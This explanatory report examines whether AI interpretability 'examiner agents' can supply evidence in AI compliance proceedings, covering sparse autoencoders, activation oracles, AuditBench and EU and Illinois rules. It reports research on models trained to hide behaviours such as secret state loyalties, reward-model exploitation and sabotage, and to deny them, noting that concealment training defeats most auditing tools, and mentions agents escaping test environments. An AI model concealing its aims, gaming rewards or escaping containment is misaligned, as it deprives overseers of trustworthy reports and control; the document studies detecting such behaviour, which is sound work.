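# AI interpretability agents as expert examiners in compliance proceedings

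## What is an AI examiner, and where could its findings be used as evidence?

An AI examiner, or examiner agent, is an AI agent that uses tools to investigate another AI model (the target model) and reports a conclusion about it (the finding), such as "this model hides behaviour X". Developers built these agents for their own safety checks, because carefully examining a new model takes researchers a lot of time and the number of models to examine keeps growing.

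A compliance proceeding is any formal process in which a regulator, court, arbitrator or treaty body decides whether somebody broke a rule on AI. False alarms are more serious there than in a safety team's work, because they can lead to a company being fined or losing a product. A safety team can tolerate a tool that often errs, since a false alarm may waste no more than an afternoon.

### What there is to examine

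A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, performs a very long series of calculations. It takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of simple units called neurons, and outputs probabilities for the next word. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on one number. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every input.

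Nobody wrote the model's weights by hand, so an inspector can't find a line of code that shows whether it favours a particular country. Anyone with full access can print out every activation, but the result is billions of numbers with no explanation of what they mean. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent and what they do.

A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to stand for one concept each. A common method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. A person or a language model then looks at the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and writes a short description of it, called a label. The label is an interpretation of the measured pattern and can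 be wrong.

Feature labels can identify a topic without showing the model's position on it, as an experiment by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench* illustrates. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and built an examiner agent to look for them. One of the behaviours was a subtle tendency to argue against AI regulation. When the agent requested the features that were most active in such a model over 50 generic prompts, the list included some with labels such as "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy". The labels were a useful hint, but a model biased in favour of regulation might well show the same features, so the agent had to question the model to find out which way it leaned.

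Examiner agents can use both white-box and black-box tools. White-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders, read or alter a model's internals. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, as when the agent chats with it.

### Why an agent is more than a tool

An examiner agent is a language model in a loop. It receives a task, picks a tool, and uses the result to choose its next step, until it runs out of turns or submits its report. The AuditBench agent records its observations in a research log and keeps a list of candidate behaviours, which it must cut to ten at most when the investigation ends. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which performs the same computation whenever someone runs it, an examiner agent has no fixed sequence of steps, so two runs on the same target model can proceed differently and end with different lists. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times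 on each model to get a reliable success rate.

### A disputed model

Suppose a regulator alleges that a developer's model secretly favours one state's interests. The regulator says the model answers most people impartially, but its advice favours that state when the user seems to be a foreign official. The developer denies this, and the regulator's main evidence is an examiner agent's report.

The agent's report might contain a feature labeled "interests of State A", a chart of when that feature is active, an experiment in which turning the feature up made the model's advice more slanted, and a dozen conversations in which the model treated an official and a student differently. It might conclude that "this model has a hidden loyalty to State A". The developer might reply that the feature only tracks news about State A, that turning up any such feature would distort the answers, and that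 the agent picked its dozen conversations out of thousands.

The case is invented, but researchers already use this behaviour for practice. Secret geopolitical loyalties are among the 14 types of behaviour in AuditBench. Asking the model about its loyalties would not help much. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny their hidden behaviours, and under the more effective of two training methods the models disclosed them on only about 1 to 2 percent of test prompts. They also list secret loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary conversation often fails to bring out. The regulator in the example therefore needs an examiner of some kind, human or otherwise.

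### Instrument, expert or investigator?

A tribunal that receives an AI examiner's report has to decide how to classify it, because courts check instrument readings, expert opinions and investigators' leads in different ways.

A tribunal considering a breathalyser reading wants to know whether the device was working and whether someone had checked it against samples of known strength. An examiner agent can be checked in a similar way with a planted-behaviour test, in which researchers train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and see whether the agent finds it. But a breathalyser measures the same quantity in the same way every time, whereas the agent chooses what to measure and reports a sentence about a model rather than a number. A good score on planted loyalties in one family of models is only weak evidence that the agent would correctly identify an unplanted loyalty in another developer's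 model.

The last sentence of the report looks much more like an expert opinion. It states a conclusion based on weighing several kinds of data, which a layperson could not have reached alone. Tribunals test an expert's opinion by examining her training, her methods and the explanations she considered and rejected. She also takes an oath and has a reputation to lose. None of this applies to an agent. The obvious remedy is a sponsoring expert, a human who presents the agent's output and answers for it, though she can vouch only for the steps she understands and has checked.

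The investigator's role is the least demanding. An informant's tip can be unreliable and still useful, because the case will rest on what the police find when they follow it up. A list of ten candidate behaviours is much like a list of tips. In another AuditBench case, the agent discovered that a model gave gushing feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Anyone who knows that trigger can type the same messages and compare the answers, so the case no longer has to rely on the agent.

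If the evidence of loyalty to State A is mainly that the agent gave a feature a certain label and judged its activity suspicious, the finding is an opinion rather than a lead, because there is no exhibit independent of the agent's judgement. Most real reports would probably mix readings, leads and opinions. In the example, the chart of activations is a reading, the conversations are leads that the developer can rerun, and the sentence about a hidden loyalty is an opinion. A tribunal that treats the whole report as only one of these will check parts of it in the wrong way.

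### What US courts ask of an expert

US federal courts have an explicit test for expert evidence, and it makes a useful yardstick even for bodies that it does not bind. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified witness may give an expert opinion if the party offering it shows that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
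- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The judge does not have to find the opinion correct, only reliable, which is a lower standard. Two experts who contradict each other can both meet it.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court gave judges five factors for assessing reliability. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) lists them: whether anyone can test or has tested the technique, whether it has gone through peer review and publication, its known or potential error rate, whether standards and controls exist for it, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. No single factor is decisive, and judges may consider others.

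Error rate is the difficult criterion for examiner agents. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rate there (above 50 percent with the best tools) doesn't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none, which the developer in the example would want to know first. Rule 702 also applies only to testimony from a witness, while a proposed Rule 707 addresses machine output that a party offers without one.

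### The European Commission

A contested finding seems most likely to appear first in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's documents and answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf and may demand access to the model.

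That access can go deep enough for white-box tools. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the procedure, mentions access to the weights and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It allows for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the Commission may make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. The small size of the evaluation unit is also a reason to expect automation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit's staff at 36, too few to examine many models by hand.

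The regulation neither provides for an AI examiner nor forbids one. Its rules on experts were plainly written for people and firms, since an expert must sign a declaration of interest, promise confidentiality and stay independent of AI providers. In judging independence, the Commission must take into account any contract the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The AuditBench agent runs on software from Anthropic, which is itself a provider, and other capable examiner agents are likely to depend on some AI company's model. An expert who pays for such a model arguably has the kind of contract the Commission must consider. This need not disqualify the expert, because the Commission only has to weigh the contract. But the developer in the example could be expected to raise it, and the regulation gives providers the right to submit reasoned observations on the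 choice of expert.

If the evaluation went badly, the provider could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. Under the procedural regulation, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and may submit its own evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with redactions, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see more of the file under confidentiality terms. Even they cannot see the Commission's internal documents unless the Commission chooses to use those documents to prove the infringement. If Commission staff ran the examiner agent themselves, the provider would surely get the report, but it is less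 clear whether it would get the agent's full log. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it broke a duty intentionally or negligently, and a finding about the inside of a model is not evidence of what its developer knew. The regulator would have to tie the loyalty in this example to something the developer did or failed to do, such as neglecting its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, however, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of infringement, even before it opens proceedings. An examiner agent's report might have its greatest effect at that stage, when nobody has had much time to challenge it.

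The regulation has no equivalent of the Daubert factors. It governs who may be an expert and how the provider may reply, but it does not require the expert's method to have a known error rate.

### Illinois, and forums that do not exist yet

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is Senate Bill 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, by bringing civil actions with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

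Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer met its duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not call for an examination of any model's internals, but the auditor could still use an examiner agent as one of its methods. The audit report must describe its methodology and be signed by a lead auditor, so a named human would answer for whatever the agent contributed.

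This law fits the disputed model badly. The framework duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and slanted advice to diplomats would rarely cause that much harm. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident is closer to what an examiner agent usually studies, since it includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. But the definition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Much of an examiner agent's work consists of such evaluations, so its finding could help investigators decide where to look for an incident without proving that one took place.

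In an Illinois state court, an AI examiner's findings would have to meet the "general acceptance" standard, an older evidence test than Daubert's. The standard comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which concerned the polygraph, another machine meant to reveal what its subject conceals. According to the National Academies, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of the polygraph evidence because scientists had not generally accepted it.

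The Illinois audits may not survive until 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar new state obligations in three areas, including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But in November 2026, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes a White House accord under which six large AI companies are to use external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a bad audit would not breach any binding rule.

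Proposals for international red lines would have governments agree on things that no AI system may do, but no tribunal exists to apply them. An AI system's secret loyalty to one state would be a natural subject for such a tribunal. It would also be very hard to judge, because that state might be a party to the treaty and present a report from its own examiner agent.

### Has anyone ruled on such a finding?

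The Illinois audits have not begun, so they cannot have produced a ruling. In Brussels, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article adds that the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. Among other things, the Commission asked how companies use outside experts to test their models.

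On 6 November the European Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible afterwards. By that account, the Commission was still gathering information and had not reached the stage of deciding on an examiner agent's finding. A party to a lawsuit could offer an examiner agent's report in an ordinary court at any time, without waiting for either regime, and some judge may already have had to deal with one.

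## How does an examiner agent get from a model's internals to a finding?

An examiner agent's report combines measurements, causal experiments and interpretations. A measurement is a number that anyone with the same model and input can compute again, such as how active a feature was on a given word. In a causal experiment, the agent changes something inside the model or in its input text and records what happens to the output. An interpretation is a language model's account of what the results mean. The developer of the disputed model can repeat the measurements and experiments, but it can only dispute the interpretations. It therefore has good reason to ask how much of a finding such as "this model has a hidden loyalty to State A" comes from each.

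Automated examiners have gradually become more autonomous. The first ones labelled single neurons by a fixed procedure. Later ones chose their own experiments but studied one component at a time, and the most autonomous now investigate a whole model.

### Labelling one neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labelling of neurons. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write labels for neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The procedure is the same for every neuron:

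1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a label, for instance "references to foreign governments".
2. A language model that sees the label, but not the activations, predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a passage.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and computes a score.

The score is the correlation between the two series of numbers. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

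score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A label scores 1 if it lets the second model predict every rise and fall in the neuron's activation, and about 0 if it doesn't help. Language models produce both the label and the predictions, so only the real activations are measurements. A high score is evidence that the label is a good summary of when the neuron is active, but the label is still an interpretation.

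The score is also too high for broad labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs four times in a passage of 100 tokens, and the feature is active on two of them. If activity is either on or off, the label "the word stop" scores 0.70, although half of its predictions of activity are wrong. EleutherAI therefore looks for both high recall (the label covers most of the text that activates the feature) and high precision (it excludes text that doesn't). One way to measure both is to give a language model a mix of texts, ask which ones fit the label, and check its choices against the feature's real activations.

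Even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation and could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Leike, Wu and colleagues acknowledged in OpenAI's announcement of the work. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two ways of reading a label. The observational reading is that the neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. The interventional reading is that the neuron helps cause what the model does with the concept, so changing the neuron should change the model's behaviour. The regulator needs evidence for the interventional reading of a feature labelled "interests of State A", but a good prediction score supports only the observational one.

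### Features and what they cause

Researchers now often label the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons. The autoencoder has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes h, the list of activations at one token in one layer, and turns it into a much longer list f of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. In its classic form, training minimises

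‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that features are labelled later, by inspection. A feature's strength on a given token is a measurement, but it depends on which autoencoder the examiner used, and an autoencoder may have no feature for the concept in dispute.

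An examiner also has to choose which features to look at. Researchers at Anthropic report that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features track only syntax or particular words. The AuditBench agent never sees the full set. Sheshadri and colleagues take the 50 strongest features at each token, have a language model score whether they share a theme, and discard the tokens where they don't. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a chart of features in a compliance report may already have gone through a similar filter, and the developer would want to know what it removed.

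Two features that appear similar can have different effects on a model's answer. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, a model answers "Green" to a prompt. Two features are active on the same word in the prompt, and both respond to green-related text and promote green-related words. When the researchers suppressed one of them, the answer changed to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing. No label based on the texts that activate these features would have distinguished them.

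Researchers can also run this kind of causal test on longer answers. OpenAI studied a model it had trained to give inaccurate health information, which had begun to misbehave more widely. The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference. They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it wrote, and graded the new answers. The first estimate is only a proxy for causation, while steering tests it by intervening on the model, although someone or something still has to grade the answers.

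### An agent that chooses its own experiments

A fixed procedure can't adapt to an unexpected result. In 2023, Leike and colleagues hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as a researcher does. Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues built an early system of this kind, MAIA, in 2024 to study image-recognition networks. MAIA could, for example, generate or edit a picture to see whether a neuron responded to a dog or to the grass around it, then use the result to plan the next test.

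Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent for language models and published its prompts and a worked example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The agent studies circuits, groups of components inside a model that together carry out one task. A researcher names the task, supplies 20 example prompts and lists the components. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, then studies the components one at a time. In each round, it reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses the next experiments, giving a purpose for each. It stops when it judges one hypothesis proven. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component.

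The agent has three main tools:

- **Attention patterns.** An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its attention pattern is a list of weights showing how much it draws on each earlier token. Reading it is a measurement.
- **Logit lens.** A language model's last step turns its final activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step early, to activations from the middle of the model: p = softmax(W·LN(h)). Here LN rescales the activations h, W converts them into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is also a measurement, but of something artificial, because later layers may still change the prediction.
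- **Activation patching.** The tool runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and records how the probabilities change. If the right answer becomes less likely, the component was helping to produce it. This is a causal experiment.

Haklay and colleagues required the agent to use patching. They warned it in the prompt that observation alone can't establish what a component does, and they forbade it to make up results. The agent can't run experiments itself. It writes a request, a separate program carries it out, and the agent receives the results as text. If that program kept a log, a tribunal could use it to check whether the figures in the agent's report are the ones it received.

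In the published example, the agent examined one attention head in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the first results, the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything, with a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" in a sentence where Gregory was the giver. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head might pick out recipients of gifts, the other person regardless of the verb, or a name near the start. It then wrote new sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and asked for a patching run.

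The agent concluded that the head identifies human recipients, and its report contains all three kinds of step. The attention weights, typically between 0.7 and 0.95, are measurements. The agent also reported that disabling the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, which is a causal result. The phrase "human recipient identification" is an interpretation, based partly on tests in which the head ignored companies. The agent added that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social life follows predictable patterns. No experiment supports that claim, but the agent stated it as confidently as the rest.

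The example also makes the agent look more capable than it is, because Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the published human account of this circuit when the researchers asked for it. Letting the agent run experiments did not consistently improve its explanations. A version that received one fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass agreed with the published accounts about as well.

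After studying the components, the system has Claude group them by function without running new experiments, using only the written descriptions and the evidence cited in them. The prompt requires Claude to put every component into a group. The overview is an interpretation built on other interpretations, and a busy reader would look at it first.

Most of the difficulty for a regulator is in the work that Haklay and colleagues left to humans. Their agent starts from a known behaviour and a list of the components responsible for it, which earlier researchers had found, but nobody has such a list for a secret loyalty.

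### Investigating a whole model

The investigator agent that Anthropic presented in July 2025 can chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, those tools led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the target. The internal evidence supplied only the suspicion, and anyone could check the behaviour itself.

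In single runs, the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings in an outer loop. This roughly tripled the success rate. Pooling makes sense for a safety team, but it complicates disclosure. If 30 agents investigated the disputed model and four reported a loyalty to State A, the developer also needs the logs of the other 26.

Agents also differ in when they stop. The AuditBench agent works until it has generated 25,000 tokens, and then has to name candidate behaviours even if it has found no convincing evidence, so its report always lists some. A compliance body would have to let its examiner report that it found nothing, and would need to know whether the agent had done so before.

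### Turning activations into words

Feature lists and probability tables are hard for a language model to reason about, so researchers have trained models to describe activations in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents one such method, in which a copy of a language model, called an activation oracle, is trained further to answer questions about activations. The examiner runs the target model on a text, saves the activations, inserts them at reserved places in the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" That question comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used it with the options in both orders because an oracle may favour the option listed last.

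*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training, in which an oracle learns to answer questions about conversations, make binary classifications, and predict the words that came before or after the activations it receives. Because of the prediction task, the oracle may learn to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that text alone, without detecting anything about how the model interpreted it. If the disputed model had just read a memo about State A's interests, an oracle might report "State A's interests" only because the memo mentioned them.

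Oracles are also open to leading questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. One oracle made up a story about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock. An oracle's answer is an interpretation of the measurements it receives.

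The main method in that paper, the natural language autoencoder, avoids leading questions by not asking any. It consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z, and a reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training the pair minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. After training, the descriptions carried enough information to account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. But the formula rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth. The verbalizer often got details of the text wrong, for instance by naming a particular king when the text only mentioned his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens.

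There is some evidence that the descriptions contain more information than a reader would get from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using English essays by writers from nine native-language backgrounds. The experimenters gave the model either the text or descriptions of a few of its own activations, and asked it to report hidden attributes such as the writer's native language. The model did better with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

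Anthropic has also used these descriptions to track down a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Anyone could read these examples, so the conclusion no longer depended on the descriptions.

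The reconstructor also makes causal experiments possible. In a poem where the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house" instead, though they count the steering as successful only about half the time. They have also given the tool to an examiner agent. In a typical successful run, the agent first got the target model to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read the descriptions of the activations across the answer, which linked the odd behavior to known flaws in the system that had scored the model during training. The researchers had secretly trained the model to exploit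 those flaws.

### From a feature to a finding about State A

In the disputed case, an agent with a sparse autoencoder and a chat window might proceed as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Kind of step | What a human still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the model on advice questions from officials and from students, and records feature strengths | Measurement | Which questions, which layer, which autoencoder |
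| 2 | Lists the features that are more active for officials | Measurement | How big a difference counts |
| 3 | Reads the texts that most activate one of them and labels it "interests of State A" | Interpretation | Whether to test the label on new texts |
| 4 | Proposes that the model favours State A when it advises officials | Interpretation | Whether this matches the allegation |
| 5 | Turns the feature up and down and collects new answers | Causal experiment | How strongly to steer, and against what comparison |
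| 6 | Asks each question twice, changing only the user's stated job | Causal experiment | How many questions, fixed in advance or not |
| 7 | Has a judge model mark each answer as slanted or fair | Interpretation | What "slanted" means |
| 8 | Writes that the model has a hidden loyalty to State A | Interpretation | Whether to sign it |

The developer objected that turning up any such feature would distort the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar worry when they steered a model's representation of a reward towards a penalty, and they compared the result with steering in a random direction. The agent can do the same. It should also turn the feature down. If the slant depends on the feature, the official should then get much the same advice as the student. If the slant persists, the feature may be a by-product, or the model may have another way of producing the same behaviour.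 In either case, the chart of feature activity loses most of its value as evidence.

Step 6 needs no access to the model's internals, and it is probably the most persuasive step in the table. Suppose the agent asks 200 questions twice, once as an official and once as a student, and the judge model marks 62 of the answers to the official as slanted towards State A but only 9 of the answers to the student. Since the paired questions differ only in the user's job, chance and the choice of questions are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The gap could still be innocent, because the model may defer to any official and assume that this one works for State A. In that case, questions from officials of State B would produce a slant towards State B. The agent would have to run that comparison before it could single out State A in its report.

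An agent with internal evidence still has to run the test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), agents predicted how editing a model's prompt would change its behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. In the State A case, an agent might guess from the feature that officials get different advice, but it would still have to send the questions to check.

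The figures of 62 and 9 both depend on the judge model's opinion of what is slanted, which people can check. For a different grading task, two of the researchers who developed the natural language autoencoder marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97 percent of them. A similar check here should use answers with every mention of the user's job removed, so that those mentions don't reveal an answer's group to the judge model or the human markers.

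The results could support a finding such as "when the user claims to be a foreign official, the share of answers slanted towards State A rises from 4.5 to 31 percent, and suppressing this feature removes most of the difference". The developer could repeat the work to dispute any part of that sentence. Calling the behaviour a "hidden loyalty" would claim more than these results show. "Hidden" implies that the model conceals the behaviour, which would require a separate test of whether it denies the slant when a user asks about it. "Loyalty" suggests a lasting aim across situations, which no step in the table tested.

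Developers don't always leave the final decision to an agent. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether Anthropic's audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company. A human auditor and an automated agent worked together to decide which models were saboteurs. In a compliance proceeding, somebody would also have to decide whether slanted advice in 31 percent of answers breaks the rule at issue, and the model's activations provide no evidence on that question.

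## How often do examiner agents find a hidden behaviour that is there?

A tribunal that receives a finding about State A will want to know how often the agent gets such questions right. Commercial models can't supply a track record, because nobody has a full list of what they hide and nobody notices a behaviour that every examiner missed. Researchers therefore rely on planted-behaviour tests, in which they know the right answer because they trained the behaviour into the model themselves. Comparing the examiner's answer with the planted behaviour, over many models, gives an estimate of sensitivity:

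sensitivity = models reported as having the behaviour / models that really have it

Both numbers count only models with the behaviour. Because an agent's runs differ, most studies count runs rather than models.

The right answer is known only if the model actually has the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this for AuditBench by generating 50 scenarios per model meant to bring out the behaviour, and all 56 models showed it more strongly than the original model did. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter check in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* to a second set of AuditBench models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. They fixed their criteria in advance and kept only seven models, whose behaviour clearly differed from the original's. If a model almost never shows its planted behaviour, the test will count an examiner's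 failure to report it as a mistake, though arguably it isn't one.

### Human teams, then agents

The best-known test of this kind, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, first used human examiners. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about the errors made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of a human. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

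Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model and its training data, and each succeeded by finding the small part of the data that described the reward models' errors. Some used sparse autoencoder features that were highly active on that data, and some got the model to disclose the objective through persistent questioning. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find the objective. A regulator with the weights but not the training data would be at a disadvantage compared with the three successful teams.

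Three out of four is a result about one model, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Agents can start afresh as often as the experimenter likes, which is one reason Anthropic built the three that it presented in July 2025:

- The investigator agent played the same game and found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many runs, the figure rose to 42 percent.
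- The evaluation agent built tests for a behaviour that it already had a description of. In 88 percent of runs, its test correctly told a model with the behaviour from one without it.
- The red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic had also used the game to develop the investigator, so even 42 percent may be flattering.

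The gap between 13 and 88 percent is mostly due to a difference in the agents' tasks. The investigator had to work out what was wrong from scratch, while the evaluation agent began with a human-written description of one of ten possible behaviours (Boyer, 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). The regulator in the State A case already has an allegation, so its agent's task resembles the evaluation agent's easier one. But the evaluation agent's failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, and a slant that appears only when a foreign official asks for advice is both subtle and rare.

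### AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger test of the harder job. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that had it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, the tougher of which penalised confessions directly. This produced four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in all.

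The examiner agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. Each configuration had 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 runs in total. A run counted as a success if a judge model decided that at least one of the agent's up to ten final predictions captured the planted behaviour.

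| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the examiner writes the first words of the target's answer. These tools did better because a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same tools scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, no better than chat alone.

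The examiner agent found hidden behaviours less often with either Petri or honesty steering than when it could only chat with the target model. Petri is Anthropic's open-source agent for testing models in simulated conversations, and honesty steering alters the target's activations to push it towards honest answers.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned the hidden behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged a success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

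The hardest targets were trained on conversations and given the tougher concealment training. The agent succeeded on them in 22.2 percent of runs across all tools. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably train its model this way, so an agent's failure to find one would be weak evidence that the model has none.

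The best scores may also be partly due to how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion reached 86.6 percent on document-trained models with the weaker concealment and 82.6 percent with the stronger, but its gains on conversation-trained models were modest. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its hidden behaviour may well produce another when asked to continue a text. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in a similar way, because the target wrote messages from people who claimed to work there when it was asked to write as the user. A loyalty that emerged by accident from ordinary training might not show up in generated text this way. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose more diffusely.

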